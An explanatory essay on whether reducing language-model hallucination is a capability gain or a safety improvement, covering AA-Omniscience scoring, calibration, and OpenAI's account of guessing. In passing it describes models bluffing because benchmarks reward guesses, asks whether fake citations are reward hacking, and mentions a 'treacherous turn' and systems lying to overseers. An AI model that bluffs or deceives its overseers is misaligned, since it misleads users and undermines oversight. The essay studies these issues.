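# Is Reducing Hallucination in Language Models a Capability Gain or a Safety Improvement?

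## What hallucination, capability and safety mean here

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting likely next words. Some of that text reads well but is false, and researchers call such statements hallucinations. Developers report reductions in hallucination both as better performance and as better safety.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong.

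Suppose a later version of the chatbot no longer does this. We could describe it as better at its job, because people use chatbots to look things up and one that invents dissertation titles is a poor reference tool. We could also describe it as less dangerous. A wrong dissertation title hurts almost nobody, but the same fault can put a nonexistent court ruling into a legal brief or give a sick person bad advice. It also matters whether the new version supplies the right title or says that it does not know.

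Here, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, which is close to OpenAI's definition. Gibberish does not count, because it misleads no one. A wrong title that the model openly offers as a guess is an error but not a hallucination. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a slightly wider definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with advisers from over 30 countries. Their definition covers "misleading" as well as inaccurate information, and their examples include outdated accounts of events.

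None of these definitions depends on what causes a false statement. The cause can be missing knowledge, a habit of guessing, or in principle something that works like an aim to deceive, and the output looks the same in each case. Much of the disagreement over whether to call a fix a capability gain or a safety improvement is about which of these causes the fix removes.

### Capability, disposition and alignment

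Capability is what a model can do at its best, such as recall a fact or solve a problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define it, crudely as they admit, as a system's performance ceiling on general cognitive tasks. Researchers usually estimate it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks given to many models and scored in the same way.

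A model's disposition is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Bengio and colleagues call this "propensity" and use the distinction to discuss loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Such a scenario would need a system with the ability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

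The same distinction applies to the dissertation title. If the title was not in the model's training text and the model cannot search for it, no change in disposition will enable the model to produce it. But any chatbot can say "I don't know", so one that starts saying it at the right moments has mostly changed its disposition. Recognizing those moments also takes skill, and some models are better at it than others, so the distinction between capability and disposition is useful but not always clear-cut.

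*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment roughly as the effort to make an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend, and adds that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment in their glossary as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which makes it a disposition. On that definition, a model is not misaligned merely because it states a falsehood out of ignorance, but it arguably is if it bluffs when its developers wanted it to admit ignorance.

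Some writers contrast capability with "aimability", which is how readily people can direct a system towards chosen goals. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list this contrast among the "dubious intuitive arguments" in the field and prefer to settle the matter by measurement.

### Two senses of safety

Safety is the hardest of these words, because people who use it disagree about which harms it covers.

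In the broad sense, safety covers all of them. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety almost as broadly, as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes to "individuals, environments, or institutions", though "unintended" excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under the neighbouring field of security. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the broad sense to research. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

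In the narrow sense, safety concerns catastrophe or deliberate harm, such as an AI system escaping control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a similar view, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, and find it throughout the field, sometimes in sources that also endorse the broad definition. In 2021, one group of machine learning researchers defined safety research as work to make the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A 2024 study of people who work on AI safety described them as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this usage is a mistake, partly because it marginalizes work on misinformation, bias and privacy. They argue that people should use the term in the broad sense, but say there is currently no consensus on its meaning.

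The choice makes a large difference for hallucination. In the broad sense, it is easy to argue that hallucination is a safety problem, because it is already causing harm. In June 2026 the journalist Mike Masnick reported on the technology news site Techdirt that a federal court in Nevada had rebuked lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, over AI-invented citations in their filings. The lawyers had already filed a corrected brief, which contained more fake cases. Nobody died or meant any harm, but judges and opposing lawyers have to look for rulings that do not exist, and a client's case rests on them.

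Bengio and colleagues list medical misdiagnoses, financial losses and mistakes in legal briefs as documented harms from AI failures, which include false information and faulty reasoning. They also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That figure does not measure how many patients were harmed.

The most serious individual claims are still allegations. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to get out of a case over false statements made by its AI, which means only that the case continues. Still, in *Navigating the ghosts in the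 machine* (October 2026), Cai reads recent cases in China, Germany and the United States as a fairly clear sign that courts there are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination.

Almost none of this counts as safety in the narrow sense, because an invented citation is a nuisance, and sometimes an expensive one, but far from a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues treat hallucination as a reliability problem and discuss it separately from loss of control, although they classify both as malfunctions. Hallucination might still matter on the narrow view in two ways. The first involves AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. A false statement in a chat window does damage only if a human reader fails to catch it, whereas an agent running part of a power grid could act on it directly. The second involves oversight. People who supervise an AI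 system partly by asking it questions need true answers, and a system with goals of its own might give false ones.

In the broad sense, safety means less harm of any kind. Nearly any gain in competence prevents some accident, so much ordinary product improvement would count as safety work. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. Anyone who adopts the broad sense needs a further test to separate safety from general quality.

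### How factual reliability came to count as alignment work

Two papers from late 2021 did a lot to get alignment researchers talking about truth-telling. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 would repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed truthfulness as a standard for AI systems and asked what institutions might enforce it. They worried less about honest mistakes than about systems that choose what to say by some criterion other than truth, such as what is most likely to close a sale, while talking to millions of people at once. They called falsehoods selected for the speaker's benefit "lies", with or without intent. They thought the language models of 2021 had little ability to select statements this way.

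Their proposed rule, that a system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", nevertheless covered ordinary errors too. Negligent falsehoods are statements that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They preferred this to a rule about honesty because a judge can check a statement against the world without knowing what the system believes. A made-up dissertation title violates the rule, whatever caused the system to produce it.

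Evans and colleagues distinguished truthfulness from alignment. In their examples, an AI system could be perfectly aligned with someone who wants to deceive other people, and a truthful system told to maximise its owner's bank balance could steal the money without lying. But they thought that progress on one would help with the other. Their most striking example is the "treacherous turn", in which a system with goals of its own behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. If people could rely on the system's answers, they could ask whether there is any situation in which it would knowingly act against their wishes.

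They also placed truthfulness on the safety side of AI research. Most AI research, they wrote, aims to make systems more capable in general, while "Beneficial AI" research, in which they included truthfulness, aims to make them more interpretable, more compatible with human values and safer. But in the same paper they list an effect on technical AI capabilities as the first side effect of the work, and a welcome one.

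Two months later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". At the most basic level, they wrote, an honest AI should give accurate information. It should also be calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and honest about the limits of its own knowledge. They mentioned using search to improve accuracy as one possible kind of honesty training, which made looking up facts a part of alignment.

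This is hard to reconcile with the more abstract account in their own appendix, where they describe alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. A footnote adds that even a maximally aligned agent can fail to do what is wanted because it has a mistaken belief about the world. A chatbot that has simply learned the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation may therefore be perfectly aligned by the footnote's standard, even though it falls short on honesty under the formula. Askell and colleagues said they chose the three words because they were simple and memorable, and that they listed honesty separately for mostly practical reasons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) still kept the formula as a pragmatic definition of an aligned assistant, and reported that its training methods improved honesty, while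 "just scratching the surface of that problem".

### What depends on the label

Whether people call a reduction in hallucination a capability gain or a safety improvement affects their decisions, most clearly about funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a field affect which research its members take seriously, whom outsiders regard as experts, and who gets a voice in policy, and that these effects grow stronger once journals and funding bodies adopt those boundaries. The Singapore Consensus of July 2026, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, draws such a boundary. Casper and Mindermann limit its scope to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and they hope it will inform research funding. Reliability doesn't fit neatly on one side of that boundary, since their passage on AI agents calls progress on reliability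 and security as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard. If customers will pay for reliable agents anyway, a funder with a small safety budget may prefer to spend it on problems that no customer will pay to solve.

The label also affects what a company can claim. Larger models often make fewer factual errors, so a developer can train one and announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing when the method improves safety no more than it improves everything else.

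Whether a method counts as safety or capability may also affect whether it is published. Casper and Mindermann argue that competing firms can share some safety results with little harm to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. But firms have an obvious reason to keep results private when those results make their product better than its rivals. A researcher who fears that AI is advancing too fast may also not want to spread a method that mainly makes models more capable. Both the firm and the researcher therefore have grounds to publish a way of reducing hallucination if it counts as safety, and to withhold it if it counts as capability. It is hard to know how often researchers withhold work for this reason, since unpublished work leaves little trace.

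When developers change a model so that it presents fewer plausible falsehoods as fact, how much of the change is an increase in what the model can do, how much is a decrease in the harm it is likely to cause, and does it raise safety by more than it raises general capability? An answer has to state which sense of safety it uses and address separately four things that "fewer hallucinations" combines: what the model knows, how willing it is to say that it does not know, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it states what it believes.

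## What a hallucination score is made of

Someone who asks a chatbot for the title of Kalai's dissertation may get the right title, an incomplete one, a wrong one, or the reply "I don't know." Researchers calculate a hallucination score by asking thousands of such questions and counting the four outcomes. Very different counts can produce the same score, so a better score does not by itself show whether a model gave more correct answers or replied "I don't know" more often instead of guessing.

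AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is useful here because the company publishes separate figures for knowledge and for guessing. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The models get no web search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

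### Four outcomes and three formulas

One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. An answer of "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it can't be certain without checking a reliable source, it has abstained. A second AI model grades the answers, and Jackson and colleagues chose the grader that agreed best with human graders.

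Let c, p, i and a stand for the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained answers. Jackson and colleagues then define three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. A wrong answer and an abstention count the same, so guessing can't lower a model's score. OpenAI's researchers think this is one reason models guess so much.

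The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, so it leaves correct answers out of the denominator. People often misread it as the share of the model's answers that are false, which is usually much lower.

The index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and counts abstentions and partly correct answers as zero. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right. Artificial Analysis now calls the index the "Net Score".

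### Three ways to improve one model

A hypothetical example shows how these measures can diverge. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 questions and then tries three ways to improve the results: training a larger model, training the original to abstain more often, and giving the original a web search tool. For simplicity, no answer is partly correct.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
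|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 50 | 10 | 83% | −10 |
| Larger model | 60 | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | 25 |
| Starting model, trained to abstain | 38 | 13 | 49 | 21% | 25 |
| Starting model, with web search | 75 | 15 | 10 | 60% | 60 |

The larger model and the abstaining model both score 25 on the index, but for different reasons. The larger model has more knowledge, and most of its improvement comes from answering 20 more questions correctly. The abstaining model has no more knowledge than before. It improves because it gives 37 fewer wrong answers, though training has also made it abstain on two questions it used to answer correctly.

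The larger model also makes 15 fewer errors than the starting model, but its hallucination rate is higher. It fails to answer 40 questions correctly, down from 60, and gives wrong answers instead of abstaining on 35 of those 40, compared with 50 of the starting model's 60. A developer could truthfully report that the number of hallucinations had fallen by 30%, even though the hallucination rate had risen.

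Web search gives the best index, although the model itself is the same and can simply look things up. It abstains exactly as often as before, and it still gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 15 of the 25 questions it fails.

The larger model has gained capability, while the abstaining model has mostly changed its disposition. With web search, the model and tool together have gained capability. All three changes reduce the number of false statements, so all three have some claim to be safety improvements in the broad sense. Their ranking depends on the measure. The abstaining model makes the fewest false statements, 13 per 100 questions. For someone who has just received an answer, the chance that it is wrong matters more, and that chance is lowest for the model with web search, at about 17%, compared with 25% for the abstaining model, 37% for the larger model and 56% for the starting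 model.

### Results since November 2025

The real models differ in much the same way. The table gives figures per 100 questions for five of them. The numbers of wrong answers and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures using the formulas above.

| Model | Date | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% | about −10 |
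| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | about 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 67 |

When the test launched in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy. GPT-5's results closely resembled those of the invented starting model. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate but guessed much less, and it had the highest index score. Only two other models scored above zero on the index. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article in which Artificial Analysis announced the test, concluded that high knowledge does not guarantee low hallucination. It also reported that larger models tended to be more accurate but were not always more reliable.

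Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate in that first round. Yet excluding partly correct answers, about 58% of its answers were wrong, slightly more than GPT-5's 56%. Haiku's hallucination rate was much lower because it answered far fewer questions. Answering less often is an advantage if the question can be looked up instead, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems that pass hard questions on to other tools. But the lower rate is not a reason to trust an answer from Haiku more than one from GPT-5.

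Scores then rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached an index of 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, but that its hallucination rate remained high. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33.

By September, the top indices on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page stood at 43 to 44. The lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), far fewer than the leading models. This rate means that when MiniCPM5-1B lacked the answer, it almost never gave a false one. The rate does not measure the model's knowledge.

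OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, improved mostly by guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by four points. It added that some other models had lost accuracy when they made such an improvement. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were nearly a real example of the invented tie. Both had an index of about 43, but Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and 24% wrong, while Astra got roughly 62% right and 19% wrong, as inferred from its published figures.

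In October Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It warns against comparing scores directly across versions, but models scored two points lower on average on version 1.1, so easier questions cannot explain the gains since then. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 when version 1.1 launched. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67, according to the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

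Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the list, but its hallucination rate is about 57%, meaning that it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on more than half of the questions it fails. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second in accuracy and has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Both the world's best models and its smallest can therefore have low rates.

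### Comparison with general intelligence

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests, as a measure of general capability. Jackson and colleagues compared this index with AA-Omniscience in 2025 and concluded that overall intelligence does not reliably predict either strong knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so much. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than several models with stronger general abilities. These few exceptions show that the relationship is loose, but the two scores could still be fairly strongly correlated across all the models.

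The contrast was even starker in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra ranked just above Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index but had a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with Carbon's 4%. Two models of nearly equal general capability can evidently behave very differently when they lack the answer.

In 2025 the Intelligence Index combined ten other tests, but it now includes AA-Omniscience, so comparing the two is partly circular. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Carbon's lower hallucination rate adds almost three points to its index score relative to GPT-6.2 Astra's, and without that difference Carbon would be further behind.

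Under the same weights, the invented starting model would gain about three points of "intelligence" by learning to abstain, while the larger model would gain about two from its extra knowledge. (The larger model would presumably also do better on the other tests in the index.) Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the Intelligence Index to lower hallucination and better performance as an agent. A developer that gets its model to say "I don't know" more readily can thus report a rise in intelligence, even if the model has learned no new facts.

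### Limits of the scores

A model that abstains from every question gets an index of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the first round. They add that no real model came close to doing this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. This is also less of a problem now that the top scores have risen far above 0. The weakness is worse in the hallucination rate, where a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%.

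The index also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues set it equal to the reward for a correct answer, but they could have chosen any number. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and an error loses k points. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns it q − k(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if k = 1, and more than 75% likely if k = 3.

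Changing k breaks the tie between the invented models. If each error subtracts three points, the larger model drops from 25 to −45 and the abstaining model drops only to −1. If each error subtracts half a point, the larger model scores higher. A pub quiz player might want a low penalty, and a lawyer citing cases to a judge should want a very high one. So the formula contains a judgement about harm, although it looks like neutral arithmetic. Among the real models, tripling the penalty would lower Fable 5.2's score from 67 to about 43. Gemini 4 Carbon makes so few errors that it would lose only about four points.

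The hallucination rate is especially easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". But Voss also puts its accuracy at 45% or more, so the rate covers at most 55 questions in 100, and Carbon answered about two of them wrongly. Fable 5.2 gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but misreading its hallucination rate as a share of all questions would give 57.

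The rates are also not directly comparable across models, because each model fails on a different set of questions. A more knowledgeable model answers more of the easier questions correctly, so the ones it fails are fewer and harder. A model may also fail a question even though it knows the answer. If it is too cautious to give the answer, it counts as having abstained, which lowers its hallucination rate. A lucky guess also counts as knowledge.

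The score also does not estimate how often people run into hallucinations in everyday use. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask, and few users begin by telling a chatbot that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Many chatbots can also search the web, which cut errors from 50 to 15 in the invented example. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs some knowledge of its own to search well. In the announcement, the company describes a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means "Model Context Protocol", and so searches for the wrong thing. That is a good reason to test knowledge without tools, but the result still does not estimate how a model with tools would perform.

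Other tests measure different things. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time, whereas AA-Omniscience asks each hard question once. The best model scored 92.4% on the DeepMind test. Voss also quotes hallucination rates of 3% to 7% for several models on a summarizing test, where the model is given the relevant text. Comparing these figures with a rate from AA-Omniscience doesn't show that one model is more truthful than another.

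### Calibration

In all of these counts, a model either answers or abstains, but people can also say that they are fairly sure or that they are guessing. AA-Omniscience counts a response as an abstention only if it contains no answer, so a wrong answer with an honest warning can still count as incorrect, even though the warning makes it much less misleading.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 60% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it had stated 95% confidence each time, it would have been equally accurate but badly overconfident. Calibration is therefore separate from accuracy, and a model that gets most answers wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is as low as its accuracy.

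Now suppose another model also gets 60 right, but has 90% confidence on half of the questions, where it gets 45 out of 50 right, and 30% on the other half, where it gets 15 out of 50 right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but it is much more useful because a user can tell which answers to check. If its developer has it abstain whenever its confidence is below 50%, it will give 45 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and its index will rise from 20 to 40. The same rule won't help the model that is 60% confident in every answer, because it will still answer every question. To abstain well, a model needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

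Jackson and colleagues say that AA-Omniscience measures "knowledge calibration", but it does so only indirectly. An abstention shows at most that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, and a very cautious model can have a low hallucination rate without being good at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. Testing calibration directly requires a stated confidence for each answer, from which researchers can calculate measures such as the Brier score or calibration error. HLE-Diamond, another test in the Intelligence Index, requires models to give a confidence score with every answer, but only the share of correct answers counts towards the index.

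## How hallucination is reduced, and what each method changes

Developers have four main ways to reduce hallucination. They can give a model more knowledge, let it search, train it to abstain when it would probably be wrong, or adjust its internal activity while it writes an answer. What each method can fix depends on why models hallucinate. The best-known account is the technical paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues. The paper makes two separate arguments, one about how models learn from text and one about how people grade them.

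### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result is called a "base model". In post-training, developers turn the base model into a usable assistant, for instance by rewarding good answers. The first argument applies only to base models.

A model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. But it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so if it has never seen the date, it can only guess.

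Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 are of species she saw only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up in similar text will be new to the model. A base model imitates its training text, which usually gives a date when it discusses a birthday, so the model also gives dates for the new birthdays, and they are almost always wrong.

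Their theorem puts a floor under the base model's error rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term lowers the floor by only about half a percentage point. The third term lowers it by about 12 points with a million examples, but only half a point with a billion. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the floor is about 19%, minus δ.

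The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration in the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not in the confidence it states to a user. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. A model with a large δ can have an error rate below the floor. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very badly. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

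The theorem assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, that each can be written in only one way, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. It also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise error rates.

Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out first and correctly answered 1. Rarity also does not easily explain why models are notorious for inventing references. Writers tend to mention a publication many times, so few references should appear only once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, acknowledges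 this and suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

### Grading that rewards guesses

The second argument is about why post-training has not solved the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores zero, and guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

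The mathematics assumes only that the model has information about how the test works and optimises for its expected score. The argument also assumes that developers choose their data, methods and models partly by these scores, and so end up with models that guess. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure how strong the effect is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically.

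A comparison in OpenAI's post helps to separate them. It uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to compare two small models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, although its accuracy was two points lower. It would look slightly worse on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy. More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

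These are two different models, so the table alone cannot show what caused the difference. The *Nature* version adds a test in which GPT-5-mini and o4-mini answered the same questions with and without an instruction to always make their best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16% right and 21% wrong, and abstained on the other 63%. With it, GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 77% wrong, almost the same as o4-mini, which got 20% right and 79% wrong. The two models apparently knew about the same amount, and GPT-5-mini just guessed less often when not told to. Its abstentions mostly avoided errors, since only about 9% of the extra answers it gave under the instruction were correct.

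### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

As with the AA-Omniscience index, the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing that confidence first and setting the penalty to match. Call the required confidence t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If q is again the probability of being right, answering earns on average

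q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. A tester can create the same incentive by awarding 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error.

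Some entrance exams have long used negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. They also propose doing this in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few specialised hallucination tests will not outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

The *Nature* version tested a simple method of reducing hallucination on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. When the questions stated no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have had a reason to reject the method. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for wrong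 answers, the method raised every model's score.

The same experiment shows that stating a penalty does not make a model cautious enough. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions are more realistic, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. Stated penalties also raise the question of whether one model can learn to follow many confidence targets. An earlier attempt to train such a model failed, and some researchers argued that a single model lacked the capacity, but more recent training experiments suggest otherwise.

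### More knowledge through scale and data

The most direct way to reduce hallucinations caused by missing knowledge is to train the model to know more. Developers can train a larger model, which retains more of its training text, or add more text. The added text repeats some facts that had appeared only once, but it also introduces new facts that appear only once.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters in the usual way, rewarding only correct answers. When made to answer, the larger model got 9.4% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified right, compared with 5.2% for the smaller one. The larger model also did better at unrelated tasks, scoring 77% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 70% for the smaller one, and 47% on graduate-level science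 questions, compared with 36%.

However, the larger model was nearly as overconfident as the smaller one. He and colleagues told each model to answer only if it could reach a given accuracy, from 0% to 90%, and measured how far its answers fell short of that target. Averaged over the targets and eight benchmarks, the shortfall was 15 percentage points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger one. On SimpleQA Verified, it was 39 points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one.

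The larger model even scored lower than the smaller one on that test when wrong answers lost points, at −0.31 compared with −0.21. Since it knew more, the likely reason is that it also attempted many more questions and got most of them wrong. OpenAI illustrates this with a question asked in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

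Adding facts late in training can make a model answer incorrectly more often. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to reproduce correct answers to factual questions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. On four sets of questions, answered without search, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers rose from 53% to 75%, and its correct answers fell from 32% to 25%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a model on answers it does not know teaches it to answer beyond its knowledge. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 83% to 16%. The training answers contained no reasoning, which may have taught the model to skip its working.

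### Search and retrieval

Search gives a model facts it never learned. In the basic version, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the user's question into a query, fetches relevant passages, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In more elaborate versions, the model reads the first results and decides what to search for next, which helps when a question requires connecting two facts.

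Retrieval usually raises accuracy, but its effect on wrong answers varies. Wei and colleagues tested the same models with and without retrieved passages, before any further training. Retrieval raised Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers from 23% to 39% and cut its wrong answers from 61% to 47%. Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers rose from 32% to 38%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53% to 54%, and it abstained on only 8% of questions, down from 15%.

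The same thing happens with questions that have no answer. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Some models kept searching for answers that did not exist, which used more computation without helping.

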